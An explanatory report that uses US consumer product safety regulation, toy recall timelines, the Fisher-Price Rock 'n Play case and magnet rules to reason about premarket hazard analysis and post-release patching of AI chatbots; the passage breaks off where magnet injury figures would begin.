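# Fixing AI products after incidents or analysing their hazards before release: what consumer product safety suggests

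## What is the difference between fixing a product after harm and analysing its hazards first?

Product safety law can require a maker to look for ways its product might hurt someone and reduce those risks before the product goes on sale. It can also require the maker to report defects and injuries after the product is on sale, and to repair, replace or refund it. Most countries do some of each, and the requirements vary by product. A new drug goes through years of scrutiny before a pharmacy can stock it, while a new kitchen gadget may go through none.

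AI products are closer to the kitchen gadget. Developers usually test a model before release, but few rules specify what the tests must cover, and developers do much of the fixing after people have started using the product.

Two invented products make the terms easier to compare. One is a toy truck whose small plastic wheels can come off. The other is a general chatbot that people use for homework, recipes and letters, and that might encourage a distressed user to harm themselves.

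### Hazards, risks and remedies

The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm. The truck's hazard is a wheel small enough to block a child's airway, and the chatbot's is text that encourages self-harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

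The guide breaks the probability down further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the truck, these are how many small children play with it, how often a wheel comes off, and whether an adult is near enough to help. For the chatbot, they are how many people in distress talk to it, how often it replies with encouragement, and whether anything interrupts, such as a relative or a crisis-line number on the screen. Even a rare failure can happen often if exposure is high enough. If people held a billion conversations a day and one in ten million went wrong, that would be a hundred failures a day.

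A hazard analysis is a systematic search, before release, for the ways a product could cause harm and for measures against them. In the guide's procedure, the maker first identifies who is likely to use the product, including people at greater risk because of age, disability or poor literacy. The maker then sets out the intended use and the foreseeable misuse, lists the hazards at each stage from installation to disposal, and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is too high, the maker reduces it and repeats the analysis. The truck's maker might notice that a family with a four-year-old often has a baby too, who could put a loose wheel in their mouth whatever age is on the box. The chatbot's developer might notice that people confide in a program meant for office work. Neither maker intends these uses, but the guide counts misuse as foreseeable if it follows from "readily predictable human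 behaviour".

Changing the design takes priority over the other measures (for example, moulding the wheel and axle as one piece), followed by adding guards. Warnings and instructions come last because users might not follow them. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product in this sense still has hazards. They tie what is tolerable to "the current values of society", which makes deciding how much risk reduction is enough partly a social judgement.

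A premarket standard is a safety requirement that a product must meet before anyone may sell it. Unlike a hazard analysis, it usually records hazards that somebody has already found. For example, a committee learns that small parts choke children, then specifies a size and a test. A toy truck can pass every test in the standard and still have a hazard the committee didn't think of. In other cases, the maker must assess hazards that it identifies itself.

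A recall is an organised repair, replacement, refund or withdrawal of products already sold. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) uses the word for all these corrective actions, not only returns, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal briefing *The Consumer Product Safety Act*. The AI counterpart is a patch, which is any change to a released AI product that is meant to stop a failure. The chatbot's developer can rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, filter its replies, retrain it, remove a feature, or restore an earlier version (a rollback).

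### Degrees of control before sale

Several arrangements lie between leaving everything to the maker and requiring a government's consent. The table shows where some familiar products fall under US law.

| Degree of control | What has to happen before sale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No specific duty | The maker decides what to check | General chatbot |
| Voluntary standard | An industry body publishes requirements, which the maker may follow | Toaster |
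| Mandatory standard, certified by the maker | The product must meet a legal requirement, and the maker vouches that it does | Mattress, car |
| Mandatory third-party testing | An independent laboratory tests the product against the legal requirement | Toy truck |
| Official approval | A government agency reviews the evidence and must consent | New drug |

Even where no specific duty applies, injured people can sue and an agency may be able to step in after sale. Thousands of voluntary standards add to this, and many manufacturers treat them as a minimum, but a new category of product may have none that fits. Hazard analysis is also voluntary for most household goods. In its advice to small businesses, the CPSC urges designers to identify hazards, consider foreseeable misuse and look for outside critics, but it labels these steps as best practice, not legal requirements.

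Certification by the maker is a fairly light duty. For general-use products under a mandatory rule, the certificate must be based on a test of each product or on a "reasonable testing program", and the CPSC lets manufacturers do the testing themselves. Some products need no test. One of the CPSC's sample certificates is for cotton trousers whose fabric is heavy enough to be exempt from flammability testing. Since 8 July 2026 most importers have had to file their certificate data electronically, but the CPSC does not require this for goods made in the United States.

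The rule is stricter for children's products, which the law defines as products designed or intended primarily for children 12 or younger. The manufacturer or importer must have a CPSC-accepted third-party laboratory test them. The laboratory checks the truck against the existing requirements for toys, but it has no duty to look for hazards that those requirements leave out.

Other agencies regulate cars and drugs. Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, whereas in the European Union an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. A new drug needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, which reviews the maker's evidence that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

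No US consumer product standard covers the chatbot, and it is doubtful that the CPSC could write one. CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* (2011), a staff compilation of the agency's founding statute, defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that reaches consumers for their use. A federal appeals court has read "article" as a distinct article of commerce, which does not obviously describe a service on a website. Voluntary standards for managing AI risk deal more with a company's procedures than with what its chatbot may write. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but it does not require an authority to approve such a model before release.

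### Broken rules and unlisted defects

Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972 to protect the public against unreasonable risks of injury from consumer products. It covers about 10,000 types of product, from cribs to lawn mowers. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the agency cannot require approval before sale, which makes new products and their hazards difficult to identify. The agency can stop imports only if they break one of its existing rules.

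Such rules are fairly rare. Since 1981 the law has generally required the CPSC to rely on a voluntary standard when it would adequately reduce the risk and most firms are likely to comply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency had issued about 40 mandatory rules and bans under its founding act by 2018, most of them before the 1981 change. That count understates how much is regulated, because one rule can apply to many products and other statutes add their own requirements. After a wave of recalls in 2007, many of imported toys, Congress ordered the agency to make several voluntary standards mandatory.

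The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is a small agency for its job. It had just over 500 staff in 2020 and coordinated 259 voluntary recalls of about 20 million units in the 2019 fiscal year, according to GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020). It may be weaker now. Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reports the fears of former staff after more than a year of cuts. The commission regained a quorum only in September 2026, when it swore in a second new commissioner, as announced in CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

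The agency handles two kinds of cases. In a regulated product case, the product breaks a mandatory standard. Suppose the truck is for children under three. US law bans such toys if they contain a part that fits inside a small cylinder of fixed dimensions, or shed one in testing. If the wheel fits, the truck has failed, whether or not a child has choked on it.

In a product defect case, no specific regulation covers the problem. If a toaster's lever sometimes jams and the bread catches fire, for example, the CPSC must gather evidence that the toaster has a defect and that the defect creates a substantial risk of injury to the public. GAO found these cases generally more complex because staff lack the clear criteria a regulation would give them. If the manufacturer disagrees, the CPSC can order a recall only after an administrative hearing, and the manufacturer can then go to court. In practice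 the agency nearly always negotiates, and the time this takes greatly affects how well recalls work.

This system takes effect after a product is sold, which can be before it has harmed anyone. Firms must report to the CPSC as soon as they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect, and the agency tells them not to wait for a serious injury.

The legal notion of a defect is broad. CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2018), the regulation that interprets the reporting duty, covers even products made exactly as their designers intended. One example is a kite made of electrically conductive material, which could electrocute someone if it touched a power line. The material is part of the kite's beauty, but its danger makes it a design defect. The regulation also treats a garage fan as defective if it fails to switch on when carbon monoxide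 builds up, even if nobody knows why it fails. A knife is not defective for being sharp, because its sharpness makes it useful and that usefulness outweighs the risk. To decide whether a product is defective, the agency weighs factors such as the product's utility, how obvious the risk is, who is exposed to it, and whether the maker could have foreseen the misuse.

Most AI failures resemble the toaster case more than the wheel case, because no mandatory standard limits how often a chatbot may give a harmful reply or sets out how to count such replies. To prove that a chatbot is dangerous, someone has to collect conversations, establish that the harmful replies form a pattern, and show that they make injury more likely among users, some of whom were already at risk. Judging a chatbot also raises questions familiar from other products. Its readiness to agree may please most users but endanger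 a few, like the kite's material. Its developer may be unable to explain a failure, as with the fan. A developer could also defend frank discussion of suicide as useful, like a knife's sharpness, because nurses and novelists have good reasons to ask about it.

AI failures resemble consumer product hazards only in part. Some break a written rule. In 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over its handling of personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service there until it had made changes. Other failures fall outside product safety law. The CPSC's statute concerns death, personal injury and serious or frequent illness, so it would not cover an invented citation or a leaked conversation.

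### How a hosted model differs from an object

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. The app on a phone sends the user's words there and displays the reply. The provider can therefore change the product, sometimes within hours, without touching anything the user owns. The truck's maker, by contrast, has to find the families who bought the truck and persuade them to act.

The two products are also made differently. An engineer specifies each part of the truck, so when a wheel comes off, someone can measure the axle and check it against the drawing. A chatbot's behaviour instead comes from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output fits a vast number of examples or scores well on set tasks. When a reply causes harm, no single weight is at fault. Developers learn what the model does largely by testing it, and a change that stops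 one kind of reply can alter others.

A change to a hosted model, whether it fixes a fault or introduces one, can reach every user at once, though some providers let business customers stay on an older version for a time. Toys are made in batches, so a fault may affect only one batch. A toy maker who switches to a different plastic must also have the affected part tested again, whereas a chatbot can keep its name while the model behind it changes.

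Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model. Its developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have a copy of the old one decide whether to keep using it. Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, both as a public demonstration and as downloadable files. In November 2022 it took down the demonstration after three days, when users showed that the model produced convincing nonsense, including articles about bears in space. The files stayed available to researchers.

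## How long does it take to recall a dangerous product?

American toy companies have taken about two years, on average, to recall a dangerous toy, counting from the day it first went on sale. Researchers call this period the time to recall. It includes any time before someone notices the defect, any time when the company knows about it but hasn't acted, and the time the company and the regulator take to agree on a remedy. Some recalls take far longer. Fisher-Price sold the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for infants, for about ten years before recalling it in 2019.

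### The stages of a case

The toaster whose lever jams would be a product defect case. GAO divides such a case into five stages: opening, evidence, negotiation, monitoring and closure.

Staff open a case when they learn of a possible hazard from the maker, a hospital or a customer. They aim to send the maker a request for information within five business days. Technical staff then assess the toaster. They may run laboratory tests, consult outside experts or interview the people whose kitchens caught fire. The staff use this evidence to make a preliminary determination that the toaster has a dangerous defect, but this is their own judgement and doesn't bind the maker.

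Next, the staff and the maker negotiate a corrective action plan, which covers the remedy and how the maker will tell owners about it. If death or grievous injury is likely, the commissioners must vote on the plan. Staff then monitor the recall and close the case once they are satisfied that the maker has carried out the plan.

The agency aims to make a preliminary determination within 85 business days of opening a case, and to agree on a plan within another 90. A case that took the full time at both stages would last about eight months. Shops could keep selling the toaster during that time unless the maker chose to stop sales.

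The public may hear nothing in the meantime. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires the CPSC to show a firm what it intends to publish about a possible hazard in the firm's product, and to let the firm comment on whether the information is accurate. If the agency wants to issue a warning without the firm's agreement, the firm normally has at least 15 days to respond. The rule protects firms from mistaken accusations, which could destroy the sales of a safe product. It also lets them argue over wording, and both CPSC officials and outsiders told GAO that this may delay recall notices. But 15 days is short compared with eight months, and the greater harm is probably that owners keep using the toaster while staff collect evidence they can't yet publish.

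A firm that wants to move faster can use the CPSC's Fast Track programme, introduced in 1995. According to CPSC, the firm must stop selling the product immediately and be ready to start a recall, with a refund, repair or replacement for consumers, within 20 working days of its first report. In return, the staff skip the preliminary determination, which saves the agency months of testing and spares the firm an official finding that its product is hazardous. But Fast Track only helps when the firm reports the problem, and the 20 days don't include any time it knew about the problem before reporting it.

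### The record from 2016 to 2019

When GAO audited this process in 2020, it found that staff had taken more than three months to reach a preliminary determination in 78 of 131 cases from 2016 to 2019. Six cases took more than a year. The agency's manual recommends a limit of three months for high-risk products. In fiscal year 2019, staff met the 85-business-day goal in only 12.5% of cases, against a target of 65%.

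CPSC officials attributed part of the 2019 result to the government shutdown that winter. They also said that complex cases need technical analysis that can't be rushed. The auditors agreed that cases vary widely, but criticised the agency for setting the same deadlines for all of them. They also found that managers assigned staff based on experience rather than the agency's system for ranking new cases by risk, so no procedure ensured that more serious hazards got priority.

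If a firm refuses to recall its product, the process can take much longer. The CPSC brought only six cases for mandatory recalls between 2010 and the audit. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven. The firm can keep selling the product throughout, unless the agency also persuades a court to stop it. This gives a reluctant firm a strong position in negotiations and helps explain why the agency so rarely tries to force a recall.

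The CPSC can also warn the public by itself, but it issued only two such warnings between 2010 and October 2019, and four in the following year. Three of the four commissioners supported the practice, while the fourth worried that the agency might use warnings to embarrass firms or gain leverage over them.

### What has changed since the audit

The CPSC has carried out all five of the audit's recommendations, according to GAO. Staff now give every open defect case one of four priority levels. Since June 2023, managers have received a monthly list of high-priority cases open for 180 days or more, so they can set new deadlines or add staff.

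The agency now reports working much faster. According to CPSC's *Agency Financial Report* (2026), 84% of cases reached a preliminary determination within 85 business days in the 2024 fiscal year, and nearly 91% did in 2025. In 97.4% of cases in 2025, the agency accepted a corrective plan or issued a public notice within another 90 days.

The improvement since 2019 is too large to dismiss, but the figures are unaudited and the goal for the negotiation stage has changed. In 2019 it counted only accepted plans. It now also counts cases in which the firm refuses and the CPSC warns the public instead, so the agency can meet the goal without a recall. The figures also exclude any time a complaint waits before staff open a case. The agency received more than 681,000 reports of harm in 2025, up from 509,000 in 2024.

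Warnings have become common. In *Safe At Home in 2025?*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray (2025) counted 38 in 2023 and 63 in 2024. There were about 120 in 2025, judging by figures from the product safety consultant Don Mays, who counted 422 recalls that year and estimated there would have been 541 if every firm had cooperated. CPSC gives a combined total of 542 recalls and warnings for 2025, a record, while CPSC (2025) put the 2024 total at 369.

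A warning reaches the public sooner than a contested recall would, but it doesn't get anyone a refund or a repair. With some sellers, a warning may be the best the agency can do. Murray found that 59 of the 63 products in the 2024 warnings were available only online, and that online sellers were more likely to refuse a remedy. Three other companies agreed to a recall and then backed out.

The CPSC planned for slower work in 2026. Its *Performance Budget Request to Congress* (2025) proposed cutting the staff from 534 to 459. It also lowered the targets for timely preliminary determinations from 75% to 70% and for starting Fast Track recalls within 20 business days from 96% to 90%. According to *CPSC Fiscal Year 2026 Operating Plan and Commission Nominee* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the agency's plan for the year gives priority to repeat offenders and to firms that break their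 recall agreements, and it continues the use of warnings when firms don't act voluntarily.

All of these deadlines exclude the time before the agency opens a case, which can be much longer. Murray links five infant deaths between 2012 and 2022 to a Fisher-Price swing, and the company recalled more than two million of the swings in October 2024. The Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home* (2024) reports that Empower Brands took two years to recall 469,000 juicers that could burst during use. In that case, 261 people complained, and 47 of the complaints involved injuries.

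### Why toy companies recall some defects more slowly

In *Safety hazard and time to recall*, Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011) studied what affects the whole period from first sale to recall in the US toy industry. Toys suit this research because the source of a defect is easier to identify than in a car, and because the CPSC publishes the recalls. The researchers examined 528 recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008, comparing those made before any reported injury or damage ("preventive") with those made after ("reactive").

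Preventive recalls, which firms make before anyone is hurt, came on average about 750 days after first sale, 150 days later than reactive ones, according to strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, a summary of the paper. They made up 62% of the sample. Design defects were behind 76% of recalls, and these recalls took about 130 days longer than those for manufacturing defects. Toy companies took much longer than retailers, who are closer to the customers.

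The researchers suspect that firms delay preventive recalls to protect their share price, because investors may treat a recall as an admission of guilt. Once injuries become public, the firm has less to gain by waiting. This is plausible, but time to recall doesn't show whether a firm was reluctant to act or didn't know about the defect. If a company finds a loose part on day 740 and recalls the toy on day 750, it has acted promptly, yet its time to recall is over two years. The sample also leaves out dangerous toys that were never recalled.

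Muralidharan, Bapuji and Hora later studied how the severity of a hazard affects the timing of recalls, using a larger set of 833 US toy recalls by 445 firms from 1988 to 2018. Muralidharan reports in *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts* that when the hazard was severe, firms took longer to recall toys with design defects, such as small parts that come off, than toys with manufacturing defects, such as lead paint.

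His explanation is mainly about blame. Toy companies usually design their own products and pay other firms, often overseas, to make them. If a factory used lead paint, the company can recall the toy quickly and let customers blame the factory. If its own designers chose an eye that a child can pull off and swallow, the company is plainly responsible. It may then want to investigate in detail and have a remedy ready before it says anything in public. strategy+business adds two practical reasons. Lead paint often comes from a single supplier and affects several companies at once, which makes the cause easier to trace. Explaining a design flaw may also reveal details of the design to competitors.

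Firms that had issued recalls before and firms selling expensive toys were also slow to recall toys with severe hazards. Researchers found the opposite for experienced firms in the car industry, according to MacEwan University, where Muralidharan works. He suggests that experienced toy firms are slow because they remember how much their last recall cost.

A simpler possibility is that severe design defects take longer to notice. A laboratory can find lead paint in the first toy off the production line, but a cord that can strangle a child may hang in thousands of homes before an accident happens. The two studies also share two authors and cover many of the same years, so their findings aren't independent. Still, they make it hard to argue that companies reliably recall the most dangerous toys first.

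### Would AI developers delay for the same reasons?

A trained model's failures resemble design defects, because there is no bad batch to withdraw and the company that trained the model usually chose the data and training method itself. No researcher has yet repeated the studies of toy recalls with AI companies, but each proposed reason for delay can be compared with how these companies work.

Blame probably matters in much the same way for AI products. A developer whose own chatbot encourages self-harm has no factory to blame, though it may be able to blame a user who worked hard to get around the safeguards, or a business customer who wrote poor instructions for the model. A company that builds a product on another company's model is closer to the toy firm with lead paint, because it can blame its supplier. On this reasoning, developers whose own product failed in ordinary use would be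 the slowest to admit the failure.

The need to investigate is a weaker reason. Finding out why a model produced a reply may be harder than finding out why a toy's eye came off, but the developer of a hosted model can often roll it back or switch off a feature before finding the cause. A toy company can also stop sales before finishing its investigation, but the toys already sold would still be in people's homes.

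Changing a hosted model involves no postage and usually no refunds, so it mostly avoids the direct costs that seem to slow recalls of expensive toys. The indirect costs may be higher, though. If users like the trait that causes the harm, such as a chatbot's warmth or readiness to agree, removing it may drive them away. This gives the developer a reason to delay the fix that a company recalling a toy with a loose wheel doesn't have.

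A toy company also can't fix its product without drawing attention to the defect, because a recall doesn't work unless people hear about it. An AI developer can often fix its product without publicity, which removes one reason to delay the fix but makes it easier to say nothing about the defect. If the toy findings carry over, they suggest that developers will be slow to acknowledge serious failures, but not necessarily slow to patch them.

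Failures could take much less time to discover in AI products. A popular chatbot may have more conversations in a day than a toy ever has owners, so rare failures appear sooner. But somebody still has to recognise them among all the other conversations.

### What happens after the announcement

Announcing a recall doesn't remove the hazard. The CPSC measures success mainly by the correction rate, the share of recalled units that firms have repaired, replaced or refunded. Its target across all recalls was 43% for both 2025 and 2026, so it could meet that target with more than half of recalled units uncorrected.

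The share of recalled products that are returned, repaired or destroyed varies by product. Kids In Danger, a non-profit, reviewed the children's products recalled in 2022 and found that this share was only 22%, as WSB-TV reported. For cars, data from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration suggest that about 62% of recalled vehicles get repaired. A car is worth the trip to a garage, and its maker can usually trace the owner through registration records, whereas few people register children's products such as rattles.

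Some of the other 78% of the children's products may have been thrown away, although Kids In Danger concluded that they were all still in homes or childcare facilities. Children outgrow things, and parents get rid of them. GAO gives the example of a toy from a fast-food meal. A parent who hears about the recall will probably throw the toy away, because a replacement isn't worth the effort. The recall has worked, but the toy counts as uncorrected. For cheap goods, a low correction rate may mean that owners ignored the recall, never heard of it, or threw the product away.

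The rate can also overstate how many consumers responded, because it covers manufacturers, distributors and shops as well as consumers. If a firm recalls 10,000 heaters and 6,000 of them are still in its warehouse, it can reach a rate of 60% without any owner responding.

The CPSC has looked for better measures, with modest results. It considered counting injuries and deaths after a recall, but the data often didn't show whether the recalled defect was responsible, according to GAO. It then planned to divide the number of visits to a firm's recall page by the number of units recalled. This ratio gives some idea of how many people heard about the recall, but not of what they did next.

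A 2020 GAO audit found that the CPSC monitored recalls unevenly. CPSC staff check recalls by visiting shops, contacting consumers or searching online. They made no checks on one recall of about 317,000 units, with 27 reported injuries, but made 25 on another of about 26,000 units and no injuries. Firms are supposed to report their progress every month, but a quarter of them sent fewer than half of the reports due. In one case the agency received no news of a recall for ten months. It has since written rules for assigning checks and begun tracking late reports.

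The correction rate for a hosted model is close to 100% as soon as the provider withdraws the faulty version, but that figure doesn't measure whether the replacement is safer. Copies of an open-weight model are harder to correct, because the developer may not know who has them and has no refund to offer users who come forward.

Recalled goods also stay on sale, especially online, where a seller can relist an old product under a new name. CPSC sent online marketplaces more than 88,250 takedown notices in 2025, though that total includes goods that broke safety rules but were never recalled. People can still die after a recall. Essential Medical Supply recalled its adult bed rails in 2021 because users could become trapped in them. Murray notes that two more people had died by the time the company announced the recall again in 2024.

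## Do safety standards that apply before sale prevent harm?

Premarket standards can prevent injuries, and the best evidence comes from standards for small, powerful magnets. But a standard helps only if it covers the right hazard and sets a sensible limit. US standards did neither for the Rock 'n Play, which Fisher-Price sold as a bed for babies from 2009 to 2019.

### What Fisher-Price knew before sales began

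The Rock 'n Play held a baby on its back at a 30-degree angle, while other baby beds were generally flat or tilted by less than ten degrees. A Fisher-Price designer proposed the Rock 'n Play in 2008, remembering that her son's paediatrician had advised letting him sleep with his head raised. Some doctors at the time wrongly believed that this prevented acid reflux.

Medical advice already favoured flat beds. In 2005 the American Academy of Pediatrics told parents to put babies to sleep on their backs on a firm mattress. It didn't mention inclined beds, because nobody was selling them. But in 2006 it warned parents not to leave babies asleep in car seats, which hold them at a slightly steeper angle than the Rock 'n Play did. According to a study in the British Medical Journal that year, sleeping in car seats could cause life-threatening breathing problems.

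Fisher-Price did carry out a hazard analysis. *Infant Deaths in Inclined Sleepers* (2021), a House Committee on Oversight and Reform staff report based on internal documents and interviews, describes three reviews between August 2008 and February 2009 in which the company's safety committee asked how the baby would lie. In October the committee rated the design "unacceptable" until staff could assure a proper position. The safety committee had about eight members, none with medical training.

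The company consulted one doctor on the question, who practised family medicine and wasn't a paediatrician. He told staff that paediatricians recommended a 30-degree angle for babies with reflux. When they asked about a small baby sliding down and becoming "scrunched-up", he replied that babies spend their whole time in the womb that way. Kitty Pilarz, the head of product safety, found this reply unusual, but the company didn't check it with anyone else. She had phoned her own paediatricians and didn't think they had called back.

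The company also had 62 babies try the sleeper at home, and their parents answered questions the next day. No doctor helped to analyse the results. Sales began in October 2009.

### How the sleeper escaped the bassinet rules

At first the Rock 'n Play fell under a mandatory US standard for bassinets, but that standard didn't limit the angle of the sleeping surface. Fisher-Price didn't have to show anyone that sleeping at 30 degrees was safe.

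In 2010 the CPSC proposed a limit of five degrees, which would have forced the sleeper off the market. Fisher-Price objected that the limit would ban products that didn't pose the risks the rule was meant to address, and that some parents reasonably wanted an inclined bed. The CPSC then excluded inclined sleepers from the bassinet standard and suggested a separate voluntary standard for them.

That standard took until May 2015. ASTM International, a private organisation that publishes thousands of voluntary standards, gave the work to a committee led by a Fisher-Price engineer. The committee set the maximum angle for these beds at 30 degrees, the same as Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play. According to CPSC officials, ASTM had no written rationale for the figure. Participants in early discussions had started from a 45-degree limit for car seats and reduced it to leave a margin of safety, although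 doctors had told parents not to leave babies sleeping in car seats.

Other companies then relied on the standard. Dorel, which made a competing sleeper, told Congress that it hadn't consulted any doctor or scientist about its design, because it followed ASTM's specifications and trusted the experts behind them. An employee of Dorel's competitor led the committee that wrote those specifications.

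Foreign authorities were stricter, though they had little more evidence. In June 2010 Australia's consumer regulator told Fisher-Price that babies shouldn't be left in the product without constant supervision. Canada's health department treated it as a bassinet, found it didn't meet the Canadian rules, and said the company could market it only as a "soother". Fisher-Price surveyed 327 expectant mothers and found they were less interested in buying a soother. It stopped selling the product in Canada in July 2011. The Royal College of Midwives in Britain advised using it for at most two hours a day, and only for play. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform found no sign that any of these warnings led to another safety review.

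American doctors also complained. In 2013 a paediatrician, Roy Benaroch, wrote to the company that using the sleeper as a routine bed was unsafe and explained how this use conflicted with the academy's guidelines. Nearly three weeks later the company replied that the product met all applicable standards, and that customers with concerns should talk to their paediatricians.

### Deaths before and after the recall

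In December 2012, Fisher-Price first heard of a death in its Rock 'n Play sleeper. A 15-week-old baby had died more than a year earlier, and the autopsy found no specific cause. By February 2018 the company knew of 14 deaths and the CPSC had counted 17. That May the agency warned parents to use the restraints in inclined sleepers, but the law on disclosing information about manufacturers kept it from naming the Rock 'n Play.

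The recall came after the CPSC accidentally sent the magazine Consumer Reports injury data that included product names. The magazine linked at least 29 deaths to the sleeper and, in April 2019, asked the CPSC and Fisher-Price for comment. Fisher-Price offered to stop sales and send owners a new warning label, but the CPSC insisted on negotiating a refund. The agency and the company announced the recall of all 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April.

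The announcement mentioned more than 30 deaths. Two years later, the House report put the number at more than 50 during the decade the sleeper was on sale. When Fisher-Price and the CPSC repeated the announcement in January 2023, the total was about 100, including at least eight babies who had died after the first announcement. Most of the increase came from late reports of earlier deaths. Consumer Reports' *While They Were Sleeping* gives a figure of at least 73 deaths for inclined sleepers of all brands, but it was published before many of these reports arrived.

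Some of the later deaths may have happened because news of the recall spread slowly. Months after the announcement, a consumer group surveyed 376 childcare facilities in three states. One in ten of those that cared for babies under 12 months said they still used inclined sleepers.

### The company's defence

Fisher-Price told the CPSC in 2018 that many of the deaths reported in its Rock 'n Play sleeper involved extra bedding or babies who had rolled over, and that product failures hadn't directly caused them. Exponent, a consulting firm it hired, calculated that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib or bassinet. When Fisher-Price announced the recall, it said that parents in the reported cases had used the sleeper contrary to its warnings and instructions. It later said it couldn't confirm that every reported death had happened in a Rock 'n Play.

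Pilarz also defended the testing. She said researchers usually study what is dangerous, so one wouldn't expect a study showing that a 30-degree angle was safe. She also said that consulting even one doctor went beyond the company's normal practice, and that 62 babies was more than it typically tested.

Part of this defence is reasonable. Babies also die in cribs, sometimes for no known reason, so a death in a sleeper doesn't prove that the sleeper caused it. A fair comparison of death rates would be the right way to settle this. But CPSC officials thought Exponent's comparison was unfair. It seemed to leave out many cribs that had been handed down or sold second-hand, which would make cribs look more dangerous than they are. The officials also thought it didn't account properly for the babies' ages.

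Blaming parents is less convincing, because under the ISO/IEC guide, makers should plan for predictable misuse, and a tired parent not fastening a harness is very predictable. In at least one case, from December 2017, the parents said they had used the restraints and found their son face down in the morning. Pilarz replied that the police suspected the boy hadn't been restrained.

### What an analysis could have caught

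The CPSC eventually paid for the research the safety committee had asked for. Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, led a team that studied babies' muscle activity and oxygen levels on inclined surfaces. The team found some evidence that babies could roll over more easily in inclined sleepers. Once face down, they had to work harder to keep their airways clear and would tire sooner than on a flat bed. Mannen's early results contributed to the CPSC's warning in April 2019, and the final report that September concluded that none of the products tested was safe for sleep.

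The study cost $248,000, less than 1% of the $35 million that Fisher-Price earned from the sleeper worldwide in 2017. The company could probably have commissioned something similar in 2008, but it might have asked a different question, because its safety committee was worried about how the baby would lie, while Mannen was investigating why babies had rolled over and died. A competent analysis before sale should still have found the conflict with medical advice and the breathing problems in car seats, although it would have been harder to predict which danger would kill the most babies.

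No realistic trial could have measured the death rate. About 100 deaths among 4.7 million sleepers sold is one death per 47,000 sleepers. If the risk to each baby was similar, a test on 62 babies had about one chance in 760 of including a death, and the company would have needed around 140,000 babies for a 95% chance of seeing one. These estimates are rough because several babies may have used the same sleeper. Testing a few dozen babies can show whether they fit and whether parents can work the straps, but it provides almost no information about rare deaths. Identifying those risks before sale requires studying how a death could happen.

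AI developers have an advantage in testing before release, because they can simulate millions of conversations. But simulated users may not behave like distressed people, just as a baby watched in a play laboratory may not behave like one left alone all night.

Fisher-Price's staff had identified the uncertainty before launch. The company accepted a poor answer, which nobody outside it had to approve. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform therefore recommended that makers of new infant products not covered by a mandatory standard submit evidence of safety to the CPSC and get its agreement before selling them. This would be more like drug approval than an ordinary product standard.

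### The rules for children's products

Congress had strengthened the law the year before the Rock 'n Play went on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 made ASTM's toy standard mandatory and required independent laboratories to test children's products. It limited lead to 90 parts per million in paint and, from 2011, to 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. It also restricted phthalates, which soften plastic.

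The act also required the CPSC to write mandatory standards for durable infant products, such as cribs and strollers. These must be substantially the same as the voluntary standards unless stricter requirements would further reduce the risk. This saves time but gives the industry committees that write the voluntary standards much influence.

The crib standard, which took effect in June 2011, was one of the first results. It banned the sale of cribs with a side that slides down, because the side could come loose and trap a baby in the gap. The CPSC had linked at least 32 deaths since 2000 to such cribs. Unlike most product standards, it also covered existing products. It applied to second-hand sales, and childcare centres and hotels had until the end of 2012 to replace their old cribs.

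It is hard to say how many lives this saved. A simple comparison of deaths before and after 2011 would not isolate the effect, because companies were recalling millions of cribs around the same time, families keep cribs for years, and many deaths in cribs involve soft bedding rather than the frame.

The rule on infant sleep products, issued in June 2021, took effect a year later. It covers any product marketed or intended as a bed for babies up to five months old, unless another mandatory sleep standard already applies. These products must meet the bassinet standard, and their sleep surface must be angled at ten degrees or less. In 2022 Congress also banned inclined sleepers steeper than ten degrees.

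The CPSC defined products by their purpose so that a new kind of baby bed wouldn't be exempt just because nobody had thought of it. But the rule can restrict products that haven't hurt anyone. Finnbin, which sells flat cardboard boxes for babies to sleep in, challenged the rule, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2022. If the rule had existed in 2009, Fisher-Price couldn't have sold the Rock 'n Play as a bed. The company might still have sold it as a soother, and some parents would have left babies in it overnight anyway.

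### The magnet rule that came, went and came back

Magnets provide the closest thing to a natural experiment because the United States restricted them, lifted the restrictions and then reimposed them. Around 2009, companies began selling sets of magnetic balls as desk toys for adults. A typical set had around 200 balls, each about five millimetres across. If a child swallows two, they can attract each other through the walls of the intestine, cut off its blood supply and make a hole in it.

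The toy standard already required magnets in products for children under 14 to have a flux index below 50 if they were small enough to swallow. The index is the square of the magnet's greatest surface strength, in kilogauss, multiplied by its cross-sectional area in square millimetres. The balls in the adult sets had an index of roughly 300 to 500. A ball with an index of 400 would need to lose almost two-thirds of its surface strength to pass.

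The CPSC extended the limit to magnet sets for adults in October 2014, and the rule took effect the following April. A divided appeals court struck it down in November 2016. The agency issued a broader rule in September 2022 that also covers magnetic jewellery and other amusements, and the same court upheld that rule in March 2025.

Injuries fell and then rose again:

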